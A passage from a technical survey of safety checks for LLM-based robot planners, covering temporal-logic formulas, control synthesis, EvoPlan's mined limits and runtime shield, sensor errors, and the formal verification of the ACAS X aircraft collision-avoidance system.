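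The 20-second deadline is "unknown" for both plans because neither contains durations. The program rejects only false formulas, so the deadline passes this check and is left to the motion search. As printed, the rules also give "unknown" for the order of driving and unloading in the corrected plan, because they do not record that a parallel group ends only when all its members have finished.

Dai and colleagues prove that this comparison is sound, meaning that if a formula comes out false, no timing that fits the plan's order can satisfy it. A plan that passes may still conflict with its formulas. For example, if p is unknown, "p and not p" is also unknown and passes, although it can never be true. A five-second deadline for the trucks would pass too. RoboGuard's theorem instead covers every plan that passes. Comparing a plan with its formulas saves time by catching some errors early, but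 it can't show that the plan is safe.

It also can't find a mistake that the plan and the formulas share, and a shared mistake is likely when the same LLM writes both. When the two disagree, the LLM may change either one, so it can remove a contradiction by weakening a formula. SafePilot prevents this by having an expert approve the formulas before the LLM starts to plan.

### Searching for a motion

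Control synthesis is the automatic search for inputs that make a machine satisfy its specification. For the trucks, it produces a run, which is a record of every truck's mode and position over time that follows the hybrid automata and satisfies all the formulas.

The framework uses SNIFF, a tool built for falsification, which is the search for runs that violate a formula. A run that violates "not φ" satisfies φ, so SNIFF can find runs that satisfy φ by falsifying "not φ". It chooses a sequence of modes and transitions, then uses numerical optimisation to choose the remaining values, such as the time spent in each mode.

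When this search fails, a feasible run may still exist. *Hybrid Automata*, the paper by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues that introduced these models, reports that whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state is undecidable, even for very restricted classes of automata. No algorithm can answer this question correctly in every case, so tools for general models will sometimes end a search without an answer.

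After a failure, the LLM receives a report that names the problem and the steps involved. Dai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. In this table, only the near-collision comes from their example, and the other three cases are hypothetical.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A run violates a formula | The trucks come within 1 metre of each other during their drives |
| Parallel steps need the same component | The arm has to unload both trucks at once |
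| A component breaks the invariant of its mode | A truck leaves the area in which its model allows driving |
| A guard stays false | A truck never reaches its target, so "arrive" can't happen |

### Three sets of routes

With the order of driving and unloading corrected, the LLM needed three attempts to find routes that worked.

| Attempt | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Last arrival | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
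| Direct | (0,0) → (10,10) | (0,10) → (10,0) | 14.1 s | 0 m |
| Detour | (0,0) → (10,5) → (10,10) | (0,10) → (5,15) → (15,15) → (15,0) → (10,0) | 37.1 s | 5.0 m |
| Shared road | (0,0) → (10,0) → (10,10) | (0,10) → (0,0) → (10,0) | 20.0 s | 7.1 m |

On the direct routes, both trucks reach (5, 5) after 7.1 seconds. The distance between them after t seconds is |10 − √2·t| metres, so they are too close from 6.4 to 7.8 seconds. SNIFF's report listed the violated distance formula and both drives.

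The LLM's detour avoided the collision by keeping the trucks well apart, but it also made truck 2 miss the deadline. Truck 2 now had to drive about 37 metres, which takes about 37 seconds at 1 metre per second.

On the final routes, each truck drives 20 metres. Both use the road from (0, 0) to (10, 0), but truck 2 enters it just as truck 1 leaves the other end. They are closest halfway along each 10-metre stretch, at √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 metres apart.

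These routes satisfy the formulas but leave no spare time, apart from the tolerance ε at the target. A truck that averages 0.99 metres per second arrives after 20.2 seconds, which is too late. The routes give the trucks far more distance than they need when a real vehicle would be better served by some spare time.

A better plan was available, in which truck 1 drives straight to its target and truck 2 drives 16.2 metres, from (0, 10) to (0, 5) and then to (10, 0). The trucks stay more than 3 metres apart, and the last one arrives 3.8 seconds before the deadline. The framework did not search for such a plan because it returns the first feasible run it finds and no formula required spare time. An engineer could add a margin by changing the deadline in the formula from 20 seconds to 17.

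### Feasible runs that miss the intent

Dai and colleagues built seven scenes, ranging from arms that stack blocks to an earthquake rescue with a crane, a robot dog and a drone. Each scene had four objectives, mostly in order of increasing difficulty. The team ran every objective five times with each model, for a total of 140 runs per model.

With the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the framework found a feasible run in 128 cases (91.4%). The researchers then checked these runs against the original instructions, using scripts and manual inspection, and found that 123 (87.9% of all cases) followed them. In the truck scene, GPT-5 succeeded every time on the first three objectives but only twice in five attempts on the hardest one.

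The five runs that make up the difference satisfied every formula the LLM had written, but the formulas did not capture the whole instruction. Four of the five came from the same scene, in which robots clean up a spill, prepare breakfast and deliver food. On that scene's two hardest objectives, 4 out of 10 feasible runs missed the intent. The overall gap of 3.5 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of the risk on a particular task.

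A repair can lose part of the instruction. Dai and colleagues saw that when LLMs were told of a collision, they sent the trucks one after the other. The motion was safe, but the instruction had said "in parallel". In the worked example, this change would make the plan miss the deadline, since two direct drives in a row take 28.3 seconds. With a looser deadline, the change could be detected only with a formula that requires parallel driving, and the LLM can leave that formula out.

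Conventional repair tools can also weaken a requirement. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach a region within 2 seconds and stay there for 8, but needs at least 3.75 seconds to get there. Malik's reimplementation of an established repair method moved the deadline but also cut the stay to 6.2 seconds. Malik's own method kept the full 8 seconds but extended the deadline to 16.6 seconds, far later than necessary. Neither change is obviously what the user would want, so a repair that alters a requirement should require a person's approval.

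### What the feedback contributes

Dai and colleagues removed parts of the framework one at a time to find out which ones matter. One version skipped the check of the formulas about steps. Another told the LLM only that an error had occurred. A third stopped as soon as control synthesis failed. The table shows the share of runs that met the original instruction.

| Model | Full framework | No check of step formulas | "An error occurred" only | No replanning |
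|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4% | 73.6% | 65.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 73.6% | 63.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.4% | 78.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |

The detailed reports clearly help. The version with the bare error message had the same attempt limits as the full framework, so extra attempts can't explain the difference of 11 to 24 percentage points. The SafePilot experiments also support specific feedback, but they used older models and only symbolic plans.

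The effect is largest in the truck scene. Qwen3.7-Plus never succeeded without replanning, and it failed all 20 runs when told only that something had gone wrong. With the full reports, it succeeded in 19 of 20. This makes sense because "an error occurred" doesn't indicate whether to move the trucks further apart or shorten their routes.

The evidence for comparing the plan with the formulas is weaker. Without this check, GPT-5 had 20 fewer successful runs, but each of the other models had only four fewer out of 140, which could be chance. The version without it also skipped a check of the formulas' syntax, so some of GPT-5's drop may be unrelated to contradictions.

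### Two comparison systems

Dai and colleagues also compared their framework with two earlier planners for groups of robots. *SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) uses an LLM to divide a task among robots according to their skills and write Python code that calls those skills. *NL2HLTL2PLAN* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM to turn the instruction into a tree of tasks and then into layers of linear temporal logic formulas. A conventional planner then produces the plan from those formulas.

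The test used two household scenes in the AI2-THOR simulator, with 40 runs for each combination of method and model. The table shows how many ran successfully.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 37 | 38 | 38 |
| SMART-LLM | 3 | 32 | 0 |
| NL2HLTL2PLAN | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these differences are not evidence of better planning. With DeepSeek and Qwen, SMART-LLM often failed because the models put explanations or formatting around the code or exceeded the 600-second limit. NL2HLTL2PLAN usually found a plan on its own grid, but converting the plan into simulator actions failed every time. Its developers had used the same simulator and reported higher success rates than existing methods, so its zero scores probably come from how the Nanjing group connected the system.

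The GPT-5 column is the fairest comparison with SMART-LLM. The framework leads 38 to 32 there, which suggests that it is better, but 40 runs each are too few to settle the matter. Across all 120 attempts, the framework found a feasible run in 117, but only 113 worked in the simulator, so a run that is feasible in the model can still fail in simulation.

### Minutes of planning for seconds of driving

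The framework took an average of 274 seconds per successful run with DeepSeek, 314 with GPT-5 and 557 with Qwen. In the truck scene, it took 334 seconds with GPT-5, while the drives in the worked example last 20 seconds. These averages exclude failed runs, so a user may wait longer and get no result.

Newer models have not removed the delay. In *CoTAMP*, Kim and Hwangbo (2026) used gpt-6.1-sol to plan for two four-legged robots that climb over each other or push boxes to cross obstacles. As in the Nanjing framework, programs check the LLM's plans and motions and report failures back to it. All 30 simulated trials produced a valid motion, but planning took around 14 minutes for movements that lasted 53 to 70 seconds. Most of the planning time was spent on calls to the LLM.

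The feasibility calculations can be much faster. For the robot with the 2-second deadline, Malik's program found the problem and a repair in 0.23 milliseconds. Dividing a route's length by the truck's speed would also be enough to reject the 37-metre detour before control synthesis begins. But each rejection still leads to another call to the LLM.

Planning times of several minutes are acceptable for a mission that starts from a standstill in a place where little changes. To handle an unexpected obstacle on the road, the trucks would need a separate controller that can stop them, but the framework does not include one.

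### From the model to the machine

The feasibility result applies only to the hybrid automata in the model. Dai and colleagues did not test the framework on hardware, and the modelled trucks reach full speed instantly and turn corners without slowing down. If real trucks accelerated and braked at 1 metre per second squared and had to stop at the corner, each 10-metre stretch would take 11 seconds. Both trucks would then arrive after 22 seconds and miss the deadline.

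Kim and Hwangbo measured how often motions that pass geometric checks fail when forces are included. When gpt-6.1-sol wrote a whole motion in a single call, 23 of 30 attempts passed the geometric checks, which covered constraints such as joint limits and collisions. Another program then looked for a similar motion that also obeyed the limits on friction, motor torque and contact forces. It failed for 13 of the 23, often because the original motion contained implausible jumps. All 30 motions from their full system passed this test, but they too have run only in simulation.

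A single feasible run also doesn't show what happens when something disturbs the machine. Reachability analysis is a stricter check that can determine whether some way of controlling the machine works against every disturbance up to a given size. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, apply this analysis to LLM-written STL formulas before planning starts. In one test, GPT-4o judged an impossible mission feasible, while the analysis correctly rejected it.

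Choi and colleagues split a formula into parts and check each one separately, so that the user can see which part is impossible. They acknowledge that this can miss conflicts between the parts. For example, if the trucks' deadline were 14.15 seconds, each truck could arrive on time, and the two could stay a metre apart, but they couldn't do both.

Engineers can also have the model predict a set of possible motions instead of a single one. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) use measurements to make this set large enough to contain the machine's real behaviour with a stated probability. If the whole set is safe, the real machine is safe with at least that probability, as long as it behaves as it did during the measurements. The team tried the method on a car brake test bench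 and proved that models of separate components keep this property when connected.

Measurements might show that the trucks' real speed lies between 0.95 and 1.05 metres per second. The final routes then take between 19.0 and 21.1 seconds, so an engineer would have to reject them. The 16.2-metre alternative takes at most 17.1 seconds, and the trucks still stay more than 2 metres apart.

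## EvoPlan: limits learned from recorded driving and checked during motion

In the truck mission, the instruction gave the minimum distance of 1 metre, and the framework finished its checks before anything moved. Many limits are harder to choose, such as how close a delivery robot may pass to a pedestrian, and a pedestrian can step into the robot's route after such checks are finished. *EvoPlan*, which Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in November, learns such limits from recordings of people driving robots and keeps checking them while the robot moves.

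EvoPlan specifies the goal and the actions in PDDL and uses an STL formula to limit measured quantities such as speed and distance. An LLM writes the plan, and the same formula applies to every action in it.

### One action from plan to motion

Suppose an office robot's plan includes "move from the hallway to the kitchen". Before the robot starts, VAL steps through the whole plan. The move passes if the robot will be in the hallway at that point and the two regions are connected. If an action fails, the LLM receives VAL's message about it and edits the plan.

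EvoPlan keeps several candidate plans and scores them, so that the LLM can continue from a promising one. A valid plan scores 1. Any other well-formed plan scores 0.1 plus 0.7 times the share of its actions that run before the first failure. In an example with coloured blocks, the first plan failed after 3 of 10 actions and scored 0.31. All 16 actions of the second plan ran, but it missed the goal and scored 0.80. The third failed after 9 of 14 actions and scored 0.55, although its first 8 actions solved the problem. The LLM removed the rest, and VAL accepted the shortened plan. The score measures how much of a plan runs, which can be a poor guide to how close the plan is to a solution.

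The robot then carries out the valid plan one action at a time. Nav2, an open-source navigation program, turns "move to the kitchen" into a route and a series of waypoints. Another program calculates the STL formula's robustness, or margin, on these waypoints. If the margin is negative, the robot does not set off.

A monitor checks for violations during the drive. In the robot trials, EvoPlan had a fast and a slower reaction to them. The fast one marked a disc around a person as impassable on the map and had Nav2 find a way around it. The slower one parked the robot and replaced the plan. A new fact in the PDDL problem, such as "route 2 is blocked", records such a failure for the planner, so the next plan can avoid that route.

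When an action finishes, EvoPlan records the effects listed in PDDL without checking that they happened. If a cup slips out of the gripper during "pick up the cup", the next plan will start from a state in which the robot is holding it.

Checks at separate moments also leave gaps, as in the earlier example of the parked lorry. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) fills these gaps by calculating the motion between commands. In its example, a cruise control system issues one command per second and must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. The commands would eventually bring the car too close, so a program called an enforcer changes them. It delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds. At 5.22 seconds, when the controller has issued no command, it inserts one to hold the speed, and it later blocks another acceleration. The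 calculation assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so the enforcer would have to recalculate if that car braked.

### Mining a formula from good and bad runs

Specification mining automatically derives logical properties from example runs. EvoPlan's good examples for robots among pedestrians come from the SCAND dataset, which Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) present in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. They recorded 138 drives, 8.7 hours in total, in which people steered two robots across a university campus with a joystick.

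EvoPlan needs bad examples as well as good ones, because a formula that allows everything would fit all the good ones. It makes the bad examples by altering the recordings. Ten procedures push one or two measurements in the wrong direction, for instance by raising the speed or bringing people closer, and an LLM adds one more alteration per clip. The procedures specify which direction is worse, but not where the limit should be.

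An evolutionary search then looks for a formula that separates the two sets. It changes thresholds, adds operators and swaps parts between formulas. The researchers accept a formula if it holds with a positive margin on good runs kept out of the search, rejects most altered runs, stays short and makes sense to a human reviewer. The result has 17 clauses, including these:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
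| Speed | At most 2.603 m/s |
| Acceleration | At most 3.213 m/s² |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | At least 0.483 m |
| The same distance, with fewer than three people around | At least 0.6 m |
| Distance to a pedestrian in front | At least 0.5 m |
| Time until a collision at the current speed | At least 0.452 s |

Every clause in the formula begins with "always", and none specifies an order or a deadline. The search could have used operators such as "eventually within 5 seconds" but rarely did. So although the formula is written in a temporal logic, it is only a set of conditions that must hold at every moment. Any order in an EvoPlan mission comes from the PDDL preconditions and goal.

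Other mining methods do learn the order of events. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) describes a method that learned temporal formulas for simple games from at most 20 example runs. Programs built from those formulas won every game in new configurations.

The mined formula is not very accurate. It accepts only 78.3% of the demonstrations, so it rejects more than a fifth of the driving that EvoPlan treats as good. On recordings from a navigation simulator, it flagged 51.8% of 1,696 contacts with people (its recall) and passed 77.7% of 2,599 stretches without contact (its specificity), so it missed about 820 contacts and raised about 580 false alarms.

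The altered runs hardly affected these figures. Without them, the same search reached a recall of 47.7% and a specificity of 79.0%. They helped more with detecting other altered runs, raising the rejection rate for the hardest type to detect from zero to 45.7%. The learned limits can easily miss a kind of bad driving that neither the recordings nor the alterations represent.

### What drivers did and what is safe

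The limits describe how four people drove on one campus, and two of the four co-wrote the SCAND paper. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of two drivers was driving in a ten-second clip, and it was right 74.48% of the time. Two careful drivers can therefore have different habits, so another group might have produced different limits. Even if everyone on this campus was comfortable with a robot half a metre away, that distance may be too small for a toddler or someone who can't see the robot.

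Some of the limits are too loose to have any effect. The drivers kept one robot below 1.6 metres per second and the other below 2.0, but the mined speed limit is 2.603. Noise in the speed measurements may explain this. The limit on distance behind the robot may partly reflect the drivers, who walked about 2 metres behind it.

The limits can also conflict. Suppose a robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a person standing 1 metre away. It would hit the person in 0.5 seconds, which satisfies the limit of 0.452 seconds, and it is still more than the required 0.5 metres away. To keep that distance, it has to stop within half a metre, which takes a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. If the limit of 3.213 also applies to braking, the robot's current state is permitted, but it can't avoid breaking one of the limits. This is the same kind of dead end as the first drive to B on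 the road map, and a formula about single moments can't exclude it.

Engineers can calculate a safe distance from the robot's speed, brakes and reaction time, and use recordings for matters of courtesy, such as which side to pass on. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) combines the two approaches by building in safety constraints before it learns an automaton from demonstrations, so bad habits in the recordings can't override the constraints.

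### The shield in simulation

The researchers tested the mined limits separately from the planner, as a shield around other programs. The shield predicts where the proposed action would lead over the next few steps. If the predicted robustness is negative and a collision is close, the shield replaces the action with the one that has the highest robustness. Some versions also give a small bonus to actions to which the original program assigned a high probability.

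The first test used Bench2Drive, a set of short routes in a driving simulator. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, controlled the car by selecting about once a second whether to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The limits came from a separate collection of recorded car journeys and included stopping at red lights.

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 4 |
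| Red-light violations | 13 | 3 |
| All infractions | 20 | 7 |
| Completed routes | 32 | 30 |
| Driving Score | 62.96 | 65.61 |

In the first column, collisions and red-light violations add up to more than the total, so the total probably doesn't count every event separately. Collisions ranged from 4 to 9 across the six bonus settings tested. The shield clearly helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

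The Driving Score rose only slightly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that the score multiplies the share of a route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The shielded car had fewer penalties but covered slightly less of its routes.

The second test was much larger. In each of its 1,839 episodes, a robot had to cross a building where people were walking around. Each episode ran both with and without the shield, and the people, layout and goal stayed the same. PointNav is an established navigation program, and the small network is a simpler imitation of it.

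| Program | Shield | Reached the goal | Ended in contact with a person | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | Off | 58.7% | 38.1% | 3.2% |
| PointNav | On | 57.6% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| Small network | Off | 32.1% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Small network | On | 32.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |

The shield halved PointNav's contacts and prevented most of the small network's. It was best at stopping the robot from driving into someone in front of it. Those contacts fell from 241 to 44 for PointNav and from 209 to 14 for the small network. PointNav's contacts with people who crossed from the side or behind fell only from 455 to 297.

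The last column gives the remaining episodes. With the shield, far fewer robots touched someone, but almost no more reached the goal, so most of the avoided contacts became unfinished trips. An unfinished trip is better than hitting a person, but the robot still needs a better way around people.

### Crowds and a real robot

In a simulated factory, a robot carried out five missions among 9 to 15 walking pedestrians with the mined formula active. It completed all the planned routes and had one collision. Its smallest distances to a pedestrian on the five missions were 0.90, 0.55, 0.40, 0.37 and 0.05 metres, so it came closer than the mined limit allows on three missions. The check applies to waypoints planned a short time ahead, and people can walk towards the robot after those waypoints pass the check.

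Larger crowds made this worse. With 10 pedestrians, the robot stayed about 1 metre away from them and had no collisions. Collisions began at roughly one person per 60 square metres, and with 50 pedestrians there were about 2.5 collisions per run. In a dense crowd, the robot may have no route that satisfies the formula, and someone can walk up to it even if it stands still.

The researchers then used a Clearpath Jackal, the small wheeled robot from the RoboGuard trials, in an office with six regions. In two runs, it had to find a backpack in an unknown location. VAL cut the first plan down to a tour of the regions, the part that could already run. When the camera detected the backpack, the robot waited 18 seconds for a new plan, then completed its mission. In four other runs, a person stepped into its path.

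The monitor in these trials used a fixed minimum distance of 1 metre, so the trials did not test the mined formula. The largest violation it measured was 0.975 metres, which means that a person was 2.5 centimetres from the robot. The robot touched nobody, but in all four runs with a person in the way, the smallest measured distance was below 0.48 metres, which would have violated the mined limit.

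The fast reaction took a median of 220 milliseconds. If a robot and a person approach each other at 1 and 1.4 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 53 centimetres in that time. A monitor that waited until the distance fell to 0.48 metres would therefore react too late, which is a good reason to trigger at a larger distance. The slower reaction, which involved the LLM, took a median of 18 seconds and is useful only once the robot has stopped.

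*EvoPlan*'s abstract says that the team demonstrated the full pipeline on the robot. The *EvoPlan* appendix is more precise about what ran in each test:

| Test | What chose the actions | Limits checked |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | A vision-language model | Mined from car journeys |
| Navigation among people | PointNav or the small network | Mined from SCAND |
| Simulated factory | A PDDL plan carried out by Nav2 | Mined from SCAND |
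| Jackal robot | A PDDL plan from gpt-5-mini, carried out by Nav2 | A fixed distance of 1 metre |

No hardware trial combined a plan from the LLM with monitoring of the limits learned from recorded driving, so the evidence for the complete system is weaker than the evidence for its parts.

### Whether a classical planner would do

As with SafePilot, a classical planner could do the search once the problem is in PDDL. Corrêa and colleagues report that such planners typically take seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. The LLM only translates the task in LLM+P, which *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) summarises, and in the later system by La Malfa and colleagues.

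The EvoPlan team compared their system with the classical planner Fast Downward. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text. The ranges cover the open-weight models the team used in EvoPlan.

| Tasks | Fast Downward | EvoPlan |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, whole scene known | 100% | 78.4–90.3% |
| Blocksworld, normal names | 100% | 99.7–100% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 100% | 74–100% |
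| ALFWorld with exploration, goal in different words | 44% | 97–98.5% |
| Blocksworld, goal in different words | 0% | 98–100% |

Fast Downward never fails in the first three rows, where the goal and the actions use the same vocabulary. In the last two rows, the vocabularies differ. For example, a goal may require a potato to be "hot" when the only relevant action makes things "heated". A classical planner treats these words as unrelated, so no action can achieve the goal. Fast Downward solved all 59 ALFWorld tasks whose goal words appeared in the action descriptions and none of the other 75.

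EvoPlan did better because it first uses an LLM to find which words correspond, then rewrites the goal. Fast Downward did not receive the rewritten goals. It solved every task in which the words matched, so it would probably have solved most or all of the others with the rewritten goals. The comparison shows that an LLM is useful for matching vocabulary, but not that it should search for the plan.

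This matching step also needs its own check. If the LLM matched "clean" to "heated", VAL would accept a plan that puts a dirty plate in the microwave. A list of matched words is short, so a person could review it once and reuse it.

A better argument for the LLM is that robots often start with incomplete information. *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning*, the source of EvoPlan's test procedure, criticizes classical planners for assuming complete models. A robot can't plan to pick up a mug before it knows where the mug is. EvoPlan can sensibly use the LLM's general knowledge to suggest where to look first. But the LLM doesn't have to write the rest of the plan either, because Fast Downward solved its 59 tasks inside the same exploration loop.

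Classical planners have limits too. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), the planner ran out of time as problems grew, so the researchers had to judge the LLM's PDDL files by comparing them with reference files. A planner is unlikely to run out of time on an office with six regions. In one set of the EvoPlan team's simulated runs, Fast Downward took a median of 0.104 seconds to replan. The LLM took 18 seconds on the robot, although the missions were different.

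EvoPlan's collection of candidate plans is also hard to justify by success rate. On 100 Blocksworld problems with misleading names, a simple loop that repaired one plan at a time solved 88, while two runs of the full search solved 82 and 74. The full search produced shorter plans, though, averaging 1.25 unnecessary actions instead of 2.24.

### When the robot misreads the scene

In the navigation test, the shield read everyone's exact position from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate positions from its sensors and determine whether PDDL conditions such as "the door is open" are true. Schwenger notes that mission-level checks usually assume these values are correct.

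The errors can be larger than the limits. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) tests path planners with sensor faults based on published measurements. The laser scanner misses glass 18.8% of the time, and the error in the robot's estimated position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If that error follows a normal distribution, a robot that estimates it is 0.96 metres from a wall on its map has a 17% chance of being closer than 0.48 metres. A direct laser measurement of the distance to a person avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the map.

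Errors in symbols are harder to express as a margin. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models answer questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" from camera images. The planner Fast Downward used the answers to make a plan, and the models then checked each action's preconditions and effects. For comparison, the same models chose actions directly from the images.

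| Tasks | Model answers questions, planner plans | Model chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 46% | 9% |
| Simulated household | 5% | 34% |

In tasks with blocks on a table, the stronger models answered most kinds of question almost perfectly, and the planner used the answers well. In household tasks, even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate when asked whether an object was open, reachable or next to another object. One episode could require up to 120 answers. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all 120 would be right only about 30% of the time.

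A wrong "no" can make the planner treat a task as impossible, while a wrong "yes" leads the robot to attempt actions that can't work. The models that chose actions directly were less affected, but they may have made little use of the images. One of them had the same 24% success rate in the household when it was given blank images. Newer models probably interpret images better, but *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports that relations between objects are still much harder for models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to recognise than the objects themselves.

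A correct description can also become outdated. After a robot moves a chair, for example, its map no longer shows where the chair is. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) separates the question of whether the robot's internal model still matches reality from whether the robot understood the instruction and whether its actions worked. Quartey's system, REALM, predicts what each planned movement will change and updates its model of the scene before the next instruction.

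When sensor errors are random, guarantees have to be probabilistic (*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, 2026). *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) selects the most likely scenes until their combined probability passes a threshold, then looks for one plan that works in all of them. If there were a 70% chance that a medicine is in the left box and a 25% chance that it is in the right one, a 90% threshold would require the robot to bring both boxes. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these probabilities. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) therefore calibrates the map's uncertainty with conformal prediction, the method behind ConformalNL2LTL, so that the user can choose how often missions should succeed.

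Monitors can also check the sensors themselves. Schwenger's examples for aircraft include raising an alarm when a barometer delivers too few readings per second, or when the altitude from air pressure disagrees with the altitude from a sonic sensor. A robot could similarly compare its camera with its laser scanner. This would catch many faults that affect only one of them, but both can miss a clean glass door, and the monitor would then report that the way is clear because the two sensors agree.

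## Aircraft collision avoidance: how conventional control software is assured, and what a language model changes

Airliners carry software that tells pilots to climb or descend shortly before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) to succeed an older system, TCAS. ACAS X is a good comparison for LLM planners because researchers have published a proof about its advice and checked its real decision table against that proof.

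### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and tries to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It can give the pilot 16 instructions, called advisories, which are all about vertical speed and never about turning. "Do not climb" is a mild one, while "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" requires the pilot to act at once.

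ACAS X chooses between these advisories using scores calculated by an optimisation program, not rules written by engineers. The designers modelled how aircraft tend to move and set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each advisory, because needless alarms disturb pilots. The program then scored every advisory in a huge number of situations. In flight, ACAS X looks up the situations closest to the current one, interpolates between their scores and issues the advisory that scores best.

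This conventional system therefore makes its decisions using a table of numbers that nobody could read through. In that respect it resembles an LLM. However, the table stays the same throughout the flight, its inputs are a few measured quantities, and its purpose never changes.

### What the proof covers

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) first works out a safe region for each advisory without using the ACAS X table. A safe region is a set of situations in which no near collision can happen if the pilot follows the advisory.

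Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and the gap between them shrinks by 1,000 feet per second. One pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches that speed. From then on, the height gained after t seconds is at least

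25t − 25² / (2 × 8.04) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

The aircraft takes 5.55 seconds to climb 100 feet. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, so the advisory is safe only if the two start at least 6,050 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, they must start at least 11,050 feet apart. The proof is even stricter because it also covers the case where the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

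*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks this proof, gives the theorem in a compact form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L means the situation is in the safe region of the current advisory, and "init" stands for basic facts, such as that distances are not negative. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, ACAS X either keeps its advisory ("skip") or picks a new one, which must pass the test ?L. The pilot then accelerates and both aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds. The theorem is that no run ends in a near collision.

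Jeannin and colleagues proved this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They explicitly assume that ACAS X has the exact position and speed of each aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. They also assume that the pilot complies with an advisory within 5 seconds, or within 3 seconds if it strengthens an earlier one.

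*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots and proves that, from a safe region, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The proof assumes a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The result is also weaker than the 2015 theorem, which covers every way of complying with an advisory, in that it requires the pilot to choose the right response.

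### Checking the real table

Jeannin and colleagues also had to check the table itself, because a proof about safe regions doesn't show that the table is consistent with them. They compared the table with the regions at all 648,591,384,375 points in the version then under development. This was feasible because they had also written each safe region as a set of inequalities, so a program could check each point with simple arithmetic instead of simulating the aircraft's future motion.

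Assuming a 3-second delay, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the test but another advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable", a category that also covers points where no advisory passes the test, so 97.7% is not a safety rate. The 2.3% is not the chance of a collision either, because the designers placed the points closer together in dangerous situations, and many of the situations are rare in real flight.

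In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an aircraft 1,200 feet higher, which is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap is 4,000 feet and shrinks by 180 feet per second. If both aircraft carry on, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off in response, the aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically at the closest point, about 22 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the advice mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the ACAS X team began to improve them.

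Many of the counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can change its advice later and the 2015 analysis assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory forever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allowed for a later correction. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how they assumed the pilot would react. The remaining counterexamples are the dangerous ones, because the advice looks acceptable but leads to a point where no later advisory is sure to help. Another 11 to 14 billion states had no advisory that met the proved conditions, but those conditions are cautious, so a collision is not inevitable in all of these states.

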